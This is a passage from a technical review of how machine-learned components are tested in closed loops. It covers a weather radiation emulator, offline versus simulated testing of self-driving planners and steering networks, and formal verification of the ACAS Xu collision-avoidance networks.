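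The most important objection for safety concerns conditions near the edge of the training data, where the emulator's errors may be large enough to spoil a forecast but too small to crash the model. The referee asked whether anyone would notice such errors. Jing and colleagues found the original failures because the program stopped, and they selected states for replay in the same way, so both steps would miss an error that only moved a typhoon's predicted path. They do cite earlier work by Song and Roh in which a second network estimates the emulator's heating error. A host model could use such an estimate to decide when to switch to the original code.

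Some of the referee's points were about the presentation. According to the text, the January rain bias was lower than the operational model's at all intensities for the first two days, but the referee thought the charts showed this only for light rain. The referee also calculated a speedup of six to seven times instead of eight. Jing replied to another referee on 30 October, the day these objections appeared, but had posted no reply to them by early November.

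### Replacing a smaller part of the scheme

Developers can reduce many of these risks by emulating less. A radiation scheme first calculates gas optics (how strongly the gases in each layer absorb, emit and scatter radiation at different wavelengths). It then solves equations for radiation travelling up and down through the layers and clouds. The Chinese network replaces both stages. Ukkonen and Hogan (2023), in *Implementation of a machine-learned gas optics parameterization in the ECMWF Integrated Forecasting System*, replaced only the gas optics in the European centre's model and kept the original equations for the rest.

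An error in the gas optics can still produce a wrong flux, but the remaining equations keep the energy budget consistent, because energy that leaves one layer enters the next or escapes from the column. The network also has less to learn because its inputs, such as temperature, pressure and gas concentrations, don't include clouds. Developers can therefore cover the operating domain more thoroughly, including carbon dioxide concentrations far above today's.

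Ukkonen and Hogan tested the network in one-year simulations of the atmosphere and ocean, with four runs for each version of the gas optics. The learned and original versions produced very similar climates. The differences between these climates were smaller than those between conventional schemes, and were not statistically significant for surface temperature averaged by latitude.

The disadvantage of replacing only the gas optics is a smaller gain in speed. The gas optics became almost three times as fast, but the whole radiation scheme only 1.5 times. This implies that gas optics took about half of the original computing time, so even an instantaneous network could only have doubled the scheme's speed. The Chinese emulator's gain of six to eight times is only possible because it also replaces the treatment of clouds and the equations that keep the energy budget consistent. Whether replacing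 more of the scheme is worthwhile depends on how much the forecasting centre needs the extra speed and how much coupled testing it can do.

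## Testing driving components in a closed loop

The host system of a driving component, unlike a weather model, is a real car on a road shared with other people. To test the component in a closed loop without endangering anyone, developers have to build a substitute for the car, the road and the other people, and any fault in the substitute can change the result.

### What a driving simulator must supply

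A driving simulator repeats a cycle many times a second. It calculates what the car's sensors would detect from its current position, passes that data to the component under test, receives a command and works out where the car and other road users will be a moment later.

The amount of sensor data a simulator must produce depends on the component being tested. The steering networks that Ul Haq and colleagues tested needed only pictures from one front-facing camera. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) equipped the simulated car in *DriveE2E* with six cameras, five radars, a laser scanner and position sensors.

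The simulator also needs a model of how the car responds to commands. Many newer driving networks are planners, which output a path for the next few seconds, and a separate controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. This conversion can determine the test result. Yu and colleagues tested TCP, a network that predicts both a path and direct commands. It succeeded in 25.5% of scenarios when the car followed the path, 3% when the car followed the direct commands, and 10% in its standard form.

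Other road users should react to the car. Simulations often use the Intelligent Driver Model for this, a formula from 2000 that sets a simulated car's speed according to the traffic in front of it. Yu and colleagues consider the existing models of reactive traffic immature, because they can behave erratically at busy intersections and nobody has a reliable way to check whether their reactions are realistic.

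Finally, the tester needs a measure of failure. It can be a single distance, such as how far the car strays from the centre of its lane. Bench2Drive, a 2024 benchmark with 220 short routes in the open-source simulator CARLA, uses a driving score:

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i \prod_j p_{ij}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty factor for one violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Under one version of the scoring rules, each instance of driving too slowly also adds a factor of 0.7. A car that finishes its route after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, while one that finishes without a collision but drives too slowly twice scores 49. Because the driving score measures driving in general, a safety case would have to count collisions separately.

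### Replayed traffic and reactive traffic

Driving tests differ in how much of the scene comes from a recording:

| Test | What the component's sensors show | Other road users | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | recording | recording | nuScenes |
| Short continuation | recording, then no new input | recording | NAVSIM |
| Replayed traffic with simulated sensors | simulation | recording | DriveE2E |
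| Reactive simulation | simulation | algorithm | Bench2Drive |

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a benchmark in which a planner receives recorded sensor data and outputs one path. The simulator moves the car along this path for four seconds, while all other road users move as they did in the recording, and then calculates a score. The planner never has to respond to the car's new position, so this is still an offline test despite the short simulation.

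DriveE2E tests driving networks in a closed loop, but the surrounding traffic does not react to the tested car. Yu and colleagues filmed 15 intersections in Beijing with roadside cameras, recreated the intersections in CARLA and selected 800 traffic scenes from more than 100 hours of video. The network controls one car and receives a new simulated view after each action, while all other road users follow their recorded paths.

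Recorded traffic moves realistically until the tested car does something different from the original driver. In one failure that Yu and colleagues show, a car driven by a network called VAD pulled away too slowly and the car behind ran into it. A real driver would probably have braked, but the replayed car could not, so at least part of this failure comes from the test. Replay can also hide a failure. If the tested car cuts in sharply, a replayed car stays on its recorded path, whereas a real driver might swerve into another lane.

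A recording from a single car can also leave out people its sensors miss, such as anyone hidden behind a bus, so Yu and colleagues mounted their cameras high above the road. When they removed every road user that the tested car's cameras could not have seen, VAD's driving score rose from 62.3 to 65.9. The changes for three other networks were smaller, and one of the three did worse, so these results only suggest that recordings from a car make the test easier.

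### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online tests in a controlled study. Their first version, reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), used two networks, and the 2021 study added a third. The networks, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition to predict a human driver's steering angle. On the competition's test video, their mean absolute errors were between 0.9 and 1.4 degrees.

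The researchers described a driving scene with 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the weather and the car's speed. They generated 90 scenarios, enough for every pair of attribute values to occur together at least once. In the offline test, the simulator drove the car and each network predicted a steering angle for every image, while in the online test the network steered the car.

To compare the two tests, Ul Haq and colleagues needed a pass mark for each. A network passed the online test if the car stayed within about one metre of the lane's centre, which experts considered safe. For the offline test, they asked what steering error would take a car one metre off course. They assumed a speed of 30 km/h and a time of 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of how long a driver takes to react and brake. The answer was about 2.5 degrees, so a network passed if its mean absolute error was below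 that. The results were:

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 | 60.0% |

In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the offline result was more favourable than the online one. In the other two, the offline error was just above the pass threshold, and the car stayed within one metre only because the road was short.

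In one scenario, the network's offline error was below one degree on every image, but the car moved more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. Ul Haq and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate, though unfamiliar positions near the edge of the lane may also have contributed.

### How much the pass marks matter

The disagreement percentages depend heavily on the pass marks. All three networks failed the online test in at least 80% of the scenarios, so an offline test that failed every network in every scenario would have disagreed with the online test in only 16% to 20% of cases. A much stricter offline pass mark would therefore have greatly reduced the disagreement without making the offline test more informative.

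The offline pass mark is also open to question. At 30 km/h a car travels 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, and

$$\arctan\frac{1}{22.5} \approx 2.5^\circ,$$

so the figure matches a car that travels in a straight line, 2.5 degrees off course. But a car with turned wheels follows a curve. If the angle is that of the front wheels, which are 2.7 metres in front of the rear ones, a constant error of 2.5 degrees would take the car about four metres sideways in that time, and 0.6 degrees would be enough for one metre. If it is the angle of the steering wheel, which typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, 2.5 degrees would move the car less than 30 centimetres. Ul Haq and colleagues could not find the unit in the competition's documentation and followed an earlier study's interpretation. The pass mark could therefore be about four times too lenient or almost four times too strict.

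The researchers argue that other reasonable thresholds, such as 1.25 degrees, would change the counts but not the conclusion. Two results that depend less on the exact percentages support this conclusion. One is the rank correlation between the offline error and the largest distance from the lane's centre, which requires no pass mark and was below 0.5 for all three networks. This correlation is imperfect evidence, because the researchers recorded every distance above 1.5 metres as 1.5, so the worst runs all tied.

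Passing offline was also a poor predictor of passing online. Autumn failed online in 84% of all scenarios and in 75% of those it had passed offline. The figures were 80% and 76% for Chauffeur, and 84% and 80% for Komanda. Failing offline was a better predictor of the online result, since 74 of the 76 cases that failed offline also failed online.

Some of the disagreement may come from comparing an average with a maximum, since two seconds of bad steering can take the car out of its lane but hardly change the mean error. An offline test that reported the error over the worst few seconds would catch this, though it would still have missed the case with errors below one degree.

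### The search for conditions in which offline tests suffice

Online tests took up to half an hour per scenario, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which an offline test would give the same result. They first identified the attributes most closely linked to agreement between the two kinds of test. They then ran more scenarios that combined these attributes and used a rule-learning program to turn the results into conditions. For each condition, they generated new scenarios until they knew its rate of agreement to within about ten percentage points.

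The two tests agreed most often for Chauffeur on straight roads beside a pavement. They agreed in 90% of the scenarios used to find this condition, but in only 71% once the new scenarios were included, which would still leave about three wrong results in ten. The conditions also differed between networks. On curved roads, the tests disagreed in 95% of cases for Autumn but agreed in 55% for Chauffeur, which steered so badly on curves that both tests often detected it.

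Ul Haq and colleagues think an offline test is enough for a network that only warns the driver, because its outputs don't control the car. But a driver who reacts to a warning changes the images the camera records next, so the loop is open only if drivers ignore the warnings.

The study shows that a small steering error does not guarantee safe steering. It does not show how often offline and online tests would give different results for a good network, because the three networks tested failed most of the scenarios. These networks also controlled only the steering and came from a competition that ended several years before the study.

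### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Later work on more capable planners confirmed that the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path is a poor guide to how well a planner drives. In a 2023 competition, the planner with the best offline results did badly in closed-loop simulation. Other researchers showed that a small network could match the best offline results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a general shift towards other kinds of test and treats distance from the human path alone as limited evidence of safe driving.

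NAVSIM replaces the distance with a score for what would happen if the car followed the plan:

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. A serious failure on either reduces the whole score to zero. TTC measures how much time the car keeps before a possible collision, C measures comfort, and EP measures progress along the route.

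Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared this score with the Bench2Drive driving score. They found 15 methods with relevant published results, eight of which had complete results on both benchmarks:

| Method | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
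| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores was 0.90, and the two scores put 25 of the 28 pairs of methods in the same order. For comparison, Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path distance and driving score across seven methods, where a perfect predictor would reach −1. The values they list give −0.14, which makes path distance look even less useful.

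The three reversals are between DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2, SafeDrive and Hydra-NeXt, and SafeDrive and VADv2. Wang and colleagues believe that SafeDrive drives too cautiously, which barely lowers its NAVSIM score but leads to penalties for slow driving in Bench2Drive. Their own data fit this explanation poorly. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, and it did better than both on every other measure that distinguished the methods. They also say that their comparison uses the version of Bench2Drive's rules that scores slow driving separately. SafeDrive may still be too cautious when other cars react to it, but NAVSIM's measures do not show this.

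### What eight methods can establish

The correlation of 0.90 is based on only eight methods, so a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. A positive relationship is very likely, but its strength is uncertain.

The comparison between individual measures is weaker still. Progress had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the driving score (interval about 0.3 to 0.97), and collision avoidance had one of 0.45 (about −0.4 to 0.9). Much of the difference comes from SafeDrive alone, since the correlations become 0.89 and 0.67 without it. Collision avoidance also ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5 across the eight methods, which left little room to distinguish between them. And progress has a built-in advantage, because the driving score starts from the percentage of the route completed.

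Wang and colleagues also tried simpler formulas. Multiplying collision avoidance, drivable area and progress gave the same correlation of 0.90, and so did adding only the last two. Ignoring collisions thus made no difference to the ranking, which shows only that this sample cannot measure how much collisions matter for safety.

Most of the published driving scores come from a single run, and repeated runs of the same method differ by about five points. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 are six points apart, so their order could be due to chance. SafeDrive's gaps of seven and nine points are harder to attribute to chance.

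Published results are also not a random sample, because researchers tend to publish methods that do well. They may also use slightly different versions of a method for each benchmark, although Wang and colleagues excluded the cases they knew about. The methods also differ in their sensors, training data and type of network. The overall correlation comes largely from the gap between weak and strong methods. Among the four methods with the highest NAVSIM scores, the correlation is only 0.6, and a developer who picked the top one would not have chosen the one that drove best in Bench2Drive.

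Offline scores may be more reliable for comparing versions of a single design than for comparing different designs. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the driverless-car company Waymo, which found that offline error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular pattern as one family of networks received more data and computing power. The pattern did not hold across families. The large study of climate emulators similarly found that offline error was a useful guide within most designs but not between them.

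### Harder offline scenarios

Yu and colleagues ask whether offline tests had looked uninformative partly because the recorded drives were too easy. On nuScenes, where much of the driving is simple, the network that used only the car's own motion had done very well. They tested a network of this kind on DriveE2E's intersections, which include U-turns, pedestrians and competing traffic. Its average error rose to 8.36 metres, while three networks that used camera images had errors of about one metre:

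| Network | Average offline error (m) | Success rate in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.89 | 35% |
| MomAD | 0.98 | 30% |
| UniAD | 1.08 | 47% |
| TCP | 2.56 | 10% |
| AD-MLP (car's own motion only) | 8.36 | 1% |

The harder offline test identified the two worst networks but put the best one third. With about 200 test scenarios, UniAD's lead of 12 percentage points over VAD is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Yu and colleagues trained UniAD and VAD only briefly and for different lengths of time, so the table doesn't show which design is better. Developers can use difficult recordings to help reject weak networks before the closed-loop test, but they still need that test to choose among the better ones.

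### Can better offline scores close the gap?

Besides the accumulation of errors, Wang and colleagues identify several structural reasons why NAVSIM and Bench2Drive can give conflicting results. Some problems take longer than four seconds to develop. A planner that is slightly slow loses perhaps 2% of its progress score in NAVSIM, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. Bench2Drive also needs a controller to turn the planned path into commands, which adds errors that NAVSIM doesn't contain.

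One view is that no offline test can overcome the missing reactions of other road users. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. NAVSIM compares its score with closed-loop results in another simulator, nuPlan, and finds that replacing replayed traffic with cars that used the Intelligent Driver Model hardly changed the correlation. But that model mainly controls the distance to the car in front, so the experiment provides little evidence about drivers who swerve, hesitate or give way.

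Several results suggest that better offline metrics can narrow the gap between offline and closed-loop results. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues found that the weak correlation between the two improved when they added images from side-facing cameras and used mean absolute error instead of squared error. Yu and colleagues tested UniAD at successive points in training and found that the offline collision rate tracked closed-loop success better than path distance did, though it fluctuated more. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test that scores a planner over two four-second stages and reports a strong correlation with eight-second closed-loop runs, especially for learned planners.

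These studies show that an offline score can predict a result in a simulator, but none of them checks the prediction against real driving. The correlation may also weaken once developers train for the score. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use NAVSIM's score as the reward in training. Such training favours any behaviour that the score overrates, just as a search that relies on a surrogate favours whatever the surrogate overrates.

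### Comparing simulators with roads

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between what happens in a simulation and what happens in the corresponding real situation. It treats variation between repeated runs of the same simulation as a separate problem. Testers have to measure this variation first, because a difference between simulation and road is evidence of a gap only if it is larger than the variation between runs.

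To compare simulated images with real ones, Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated drives with stretches of the competition's video that had similar steering angles, then measured each network's offline error on both. The errors differed by an average of 0.7 degrees for Autumn, 0.6 for Komanda and 2.0 for Chauffeur. They accepted differences of up to 2.5 degrees and concluded that simulated images were a reliable substitute. That tolerance is generous, since it is larger than any network's average error on real images. For Chauffeur, even the average difference was larger than the network's average error on the whole video. All the scenes were sunny, and the comparison covered only the images, not how the simulated car moved.

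Yu and colleagues more recently measured a much larger gap. They trained a network to detect vehicles in DriveE2E's simulated images. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.632 on other simulated images but 0.129 on real images from nuScenes. The same type of network scored 0.591 on the nuScenes images after training on real ones. The simulator may not account for the entire drop, because detectors also get worse when they move between two real cars with different cameras. Still, the result shows that a score on simulated images can't be assumed to hold on the road.

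Yu and colleagues did not test their planners in a real car. They point out that traffic at an intersection never repeats exactly, so two planners would not face the same situation, and that controlling the traffic could endanger other road users. Yang and colleagues list the small number of tests in real vehicles as one of the field's open problems.

One way around these difficulties is to use a small vehicle indoors. Lambertenghi (2025) built a small car with a camera and laser scanner, along with a digital copy of it. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compares purely simulated, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and fully real tests for two types of driving system. Because these tests combine real and simulated parts to different degrees, comparing them can help show whether a gap between simulation and reality comes from the sensors, the car's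 movements or the resulting behaviour. However, a small indoor car does not experience rain, motorway speeds or real traffic.

*Sim2Val* (2025) compares simulated driving with real road tests. The researchers selected intersections, bends and stops from drives in which a learned planner controlled the car. They recreated each event in a simulator, replayed the first two seconds from the recording and let the planner drive for the next eight. Measures such as the average distance from the lane's centre were highly correlated between the real and simulated versions.

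A correlation of this kind can be useful even if the simulator is consistently wrong. Suppose that testers have real and simulated results for the same $n$ events, with averages $\bar F$ and $\bar G$, and a simulated average $\bar G'$ from a much larger number of similar events. They can estimate the real average as

$$\hat\mu = \bar F + \beta\,(\bar G' - \bar G),$$

where $\beta$ describes how strongly the real result changes with the simulated one. If the simulator always places the car 20 centimetres too far to the left, the error cancels in the brackets. The large simulated sample only corrects for the chance that the $n$ road events were unusually easy or hard.

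With a correlation of $\rho$, this reduces the variance of the estimate to, at best, $1 - \rho^2$ times its original value. In an experiment on nuPlan intersection data, *Sim2Val* reports $\rho^2 = 0.57$, which is at best equivalent to running 2.3 times as many tests. The method works well for quantities that vary in ordinary driving, such as distance from the lane's centre. If the road tests contain no collisions, however, they cannot show whether simulated collisions correspond to real ones.

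## Proving properties of the closed loop: the aircraft collision avoidance networks

The tests described so far, offline or coupled, cover a finite number of cases, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input in a region, including combinations no tester would think to try. The networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision avoidance table have become a popular benchmark for such proofs.

### The table and its networks

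ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft an advisory every second. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The seven inputs are:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- the speeds of both aircraft (two inputs)
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
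- the previous advisory.

In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, replaced the table of over 2 gigabytes with a network about a thousandth of its size. Small errors could change the choice between nearly equal advisories, so the researchers trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that lowered the score of the best advisory or raised the score of another. Where the table advised a turn, the network trained this way gave the same advisory 90% to 94% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% after ordinary training.

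That network took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. In their 2018 study, Julian and colleagues instead used 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the table led to 1.47 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters. The rate was 1.85 with the first set of small networks and 1.45 after two improvements to the training, so by this measure the improved networks and the table were about equally safe.

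The proofs below concern a similar set of 45 networks. Each has six layers of 50 units, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes. These networks are an early research prototype, not the fielded system, so their faults are not evidence of faults in equipment that aircraft carry.

### Proofs about a single advisory

Open-loop verification proves a statement about one use of a network $f$:

$$\text{for every } x \in X,\quad f(x) \in Y,$$

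where $X$ is a region of inputs and $Y$ is the set of acceptable outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, developed an algorithm that looks for a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output falls outside $Y$. If the algorithm can establish that none exists, the statement is true.

The difficulty comes from the network's units. Each one calculates a weighted sum $s$ and outputs $\max(0, s)$, so it either passes the sum on or outputs zero. With 300 units there are $2^{300}$ combinations of these two states, far too many to check separately. Reluplex avoids most of them as follows:

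1. It treats the network as a set of linear equations and at first ignores the rule that connects each unit's sum to its output.
2. It finds values that satisfy the equations, using the simplex method, a standard technique for linear problems.
3. If a unit's output does not equal $\max(0, s)$, it corrects one of the two values and adjusts the rest.
4. If the same unit keeps needing correction, it considers the two states of that unit as separate cases.

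Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units in this way settled the state of all the others.

Under one property, the network should never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The property applies when the two are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart, the aircraft's own speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960 (1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h). Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks they checked, in just under eight hours of computing.

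The proof does not show whether the aircraft avoids a collision. In this case, it cannot avoid one if both aircraft are at the same altitude. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, and passing within 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. The network gives a sensible advisory, but safety depends on what it advised during the previous minute. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call such properties sanity checks in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

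Such checks can still find faults. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties and found violations of two. One violation was a real disagreement with the table, which simulations had also revealed and which the developers planned to correct by retraining. The other property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but they later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so the fault lay in the property. Reluplex also timed out on one property and on four networks for another. Because its arithmetic involves rounding, Katz and colleagues do not claim that its proofs are completely rigorous.

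### Working backwards from a collision

Closed-loop verification includes the motion of the aircraft and the whole sequence of advisories. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted it for the full range of speeds and directions. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at a constant speed.
- The aircraft also keeps a constant speed, and follows every advisory immediately and exactly.
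- The sensors make no errors.

A real system would have to cope with noisy measurements, intruders that turn and pilots who react late. A failure that occurs without these difficulties must come from the advisories or from the system's limits.

The method uses quantisation, rounding the positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so the analyst can run it on each one without reasoning about its internal units. The analysis also works backwards from collisions, so it covers only situations that could lead to one.

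Going backwards is easy for the aircraft's motion. An aircraft at position $(x, y)$ that turns at a constant rate $c$ obeys

$$\ddot{x} = -c\,\dot{y}, \qquad \ddot{y} = c\,\dot{x}.$$

These equations are linear, so a single matrix gives the positions and velocities one second earlier. If $S$ is a set of states and $A_c$ is the matrix of the equations, the set of earlier states is exactly $e^{-A_c}S$. The search has four steps:

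1. Divide all collision states into small sets. A collision state has the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with no vertical separation.
2. For each set, and for each advisory that could have led to it, calculate the states one second earlier.
3. Round those states and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which a network would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, nothing leads to this collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart (about 18.5 kilometres), which is beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete path from a safe start to a collision.

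If step 4 runs out of states for every set, the rounded system is safe, because any path to a collision would have to end in one of the sets, and the search would have followed it back to its start.

When the search finds a path, that path may exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore run a simulation from the same starting state with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft then avoid each other, Bak and Tran halve the size of the rounding steps and search again.

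### Four encounters that end in collision

The first search rounded positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 sets of collision states. It usually took less than a minute to find a path that also led to a collision without rounding. Bak and Tran describe four such encounters, two from this search and two from later searches over narrower ranges of speed:

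| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Duration (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing intruder | 140 | 1,113 | 58 | The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to escape |
| Intruder from behind | 114 | 1,100 | 61 | The system turns the aircraft into the intruder's path |
| Fast aircraft | 964 | 1,198 | 75 | The system keeps advising a right turn in the final seconds |
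| Slower intruder | 111 | 390 | 159 | The advisory switches from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

The encounter with the intruder from behind is the most troubling. Based on the starting positions and speeds, the intruder would have passed about 4,300 feet away if the aircraft had flown straight. Bak and Tran point out that the usual measure of safety, the number of near collisions with and without the system, can improve even if the system causes some collisions.

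The encounter with the slower intruder suggests a programming problem. Angles of −180 and 180 degrees both mean that the intruder is directly behind the aircraft, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. The advisory switched when the angle jumped from one end to the other, and Bak and Tran think this probably caused the collision.

In the other three encounters, the intruder flies at about the speed of sound or faster, which few aircraft do. The fast-aircraft case is also marginal, with a final distance of 498.5 feet against a limit of 500. The slower intruder, at about 430 km/h, is more typical of ordinary traffic.

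Random simulation would probably have missed the collisions at less extreme speeds. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each, with both aircraft at the same altitude. An average batch contained 17 collisions, or one in 88,000 encounters. None of the collisions in the 150 million encounters involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, collisions were about 240 times rarer. These rates come from sampling all speeds and directions evenly, so they are not estimates of risk in real air traffic.

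### Whether the original table fails too

Bak and Tran do not report running the original table in the four encounters, so their results do not establish that compression caused the collisions. It may not have caused the one with the crossing intruder, because the networks advised a turn as soon as they could, and a table with the same limit on range might also have advised it too late. The jump in the angle is more likely to be a fault of the networks, because a table can store the same scores at both ends of the angle's range.

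The table also leads to near collisions in simulation, although noisy sensors and manoeuvring intruders contribute to these. Julian and colleagues show an encounter in which the network alerts seven seconds earlier than the table and so avoids a near collision that the table does not. Running the table from Bak and Tran's four starting states would show in which of them it also fails. Until someone does this, the evidence supports the claim that the prototype networks are unsafe in some encounters, but not that they are less safe than the table.

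### A proof for fast aircraft

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With finer rounding, they proved the system safe in this range. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The fast-aircraft collision in the table, at 964 feet per second, is just below the range.

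The proof applies to the system with rounding, so an aircraft would have to run the rounding step as well as the networks. Rounding makes the system behave like a large table again, though without storing one. Rounding also brings back some of the artificial jumps between neighbouring states that a smooth network can remove.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 1,000 feet per second, close 2,000 feet between checks. That is twice the width of the collision zone, so they could pass through it without being detected. Bak and Tran say that enlarging the sets could cover the time between checks, but their reported proof does not do so.

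A proof for part of the operating domain can still be useful if the host system reliably switches to another method outside that part. Here, however, the proof covers a range of speeds that hardly any unmanned aircraft reach.

### Why reachable sets swell

Reachability analysis means calculating every state that a system can reach from a set of starting states, or every state from which it can reach a collision. Bak and Tran could calculate these sets exactly because their idealised aircraft obeyed linear equations. With uncertain turn rates or more complicated motion, analysts usually have to use an over-approximation, a set that contains every reachable state but may also contain states the system cannot reach. If this set contains no collision, the system is safe under the stated assumptions, but any collision it does contain may be real or a false alarm.

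Julian and Kochenderfer used over-approximation on two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs or descents. They divided the states into cells, used verification tools to find every advisory the network could give in each cell, and found every cell the aircraft might reach next within a permitted range of accelerations or turn rates. They proved both systems safe for limited ranges but found possible collisions for wider ones. The method can also include sensor errors and delayed pilot reactions, which Bak and Tran's analysis leaves out.

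Over-approximations tend to grow at every step. Suppose an analyst always encloses the reachable states in an upright square, and one step of the system rotates them by 45 degrees without changing their size. The upright square that encloses a rotated square is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. If the analyst starts each step from the enclosing square, the square is 32 times as wide after ten steps, although the true set has not grown. This growth is called the wrapping effect, and in the error recursion it gives the analysis $L \approx 1.4$ when the system's true $L$ is 1. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that the effect often made errors grow rapidly when researchers directly combined the analysis of a network with the analysis of the system it controls.

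Smaller cells reduce the excess, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of variables. At 100 divisions per variable, three variables give a million cells and five give 10 billion. Julian and Kochenderfer fixed both speeds in their turning system, which left fewer variables to divide. Their analysis still involved 74 million cells and took 227 processor hours, according to Bak and Tran. At the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's own method took 61 seconds, or at most about two processor hours on their server, but they assumed exact turns and perfect sensors.

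### What newer tools can handle

The largest problem that a tool can handle depends on the network, the number of variables and steps, and the size of the starting set. For example, the networks in Bak and Tran's case are tiny by current standards and each receives only five numbers, yet earlier closed-loop analyses of the same system had covered only small sets of starting states.

Tools from 2026 still face the same limits. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that highly precise methods scale poorly and that nonlinear motion makes the problem harder. Most tools work forwards from the starting states, because it is difficult to calculate which inputs could have produced a given network output. Bak and Tran avoided this difficulty by running the networks forwards on rounded states. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback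 Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) develops new backward methods and combines them with forward analysis. FABRIC also combines the two and reports better performance as a result, but its stated aim is only to reduce some of the limits on scale.

### Replacing the camera with a model

Camera inputs make the problem much harder. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) points out that even defining the set of inputs a proof should cover is difficult, because many arrays of pixel values are not possible photographs. There is also no exact formula for the image a camera will record from a given position, since the image also depends on light, weather and everything in view.

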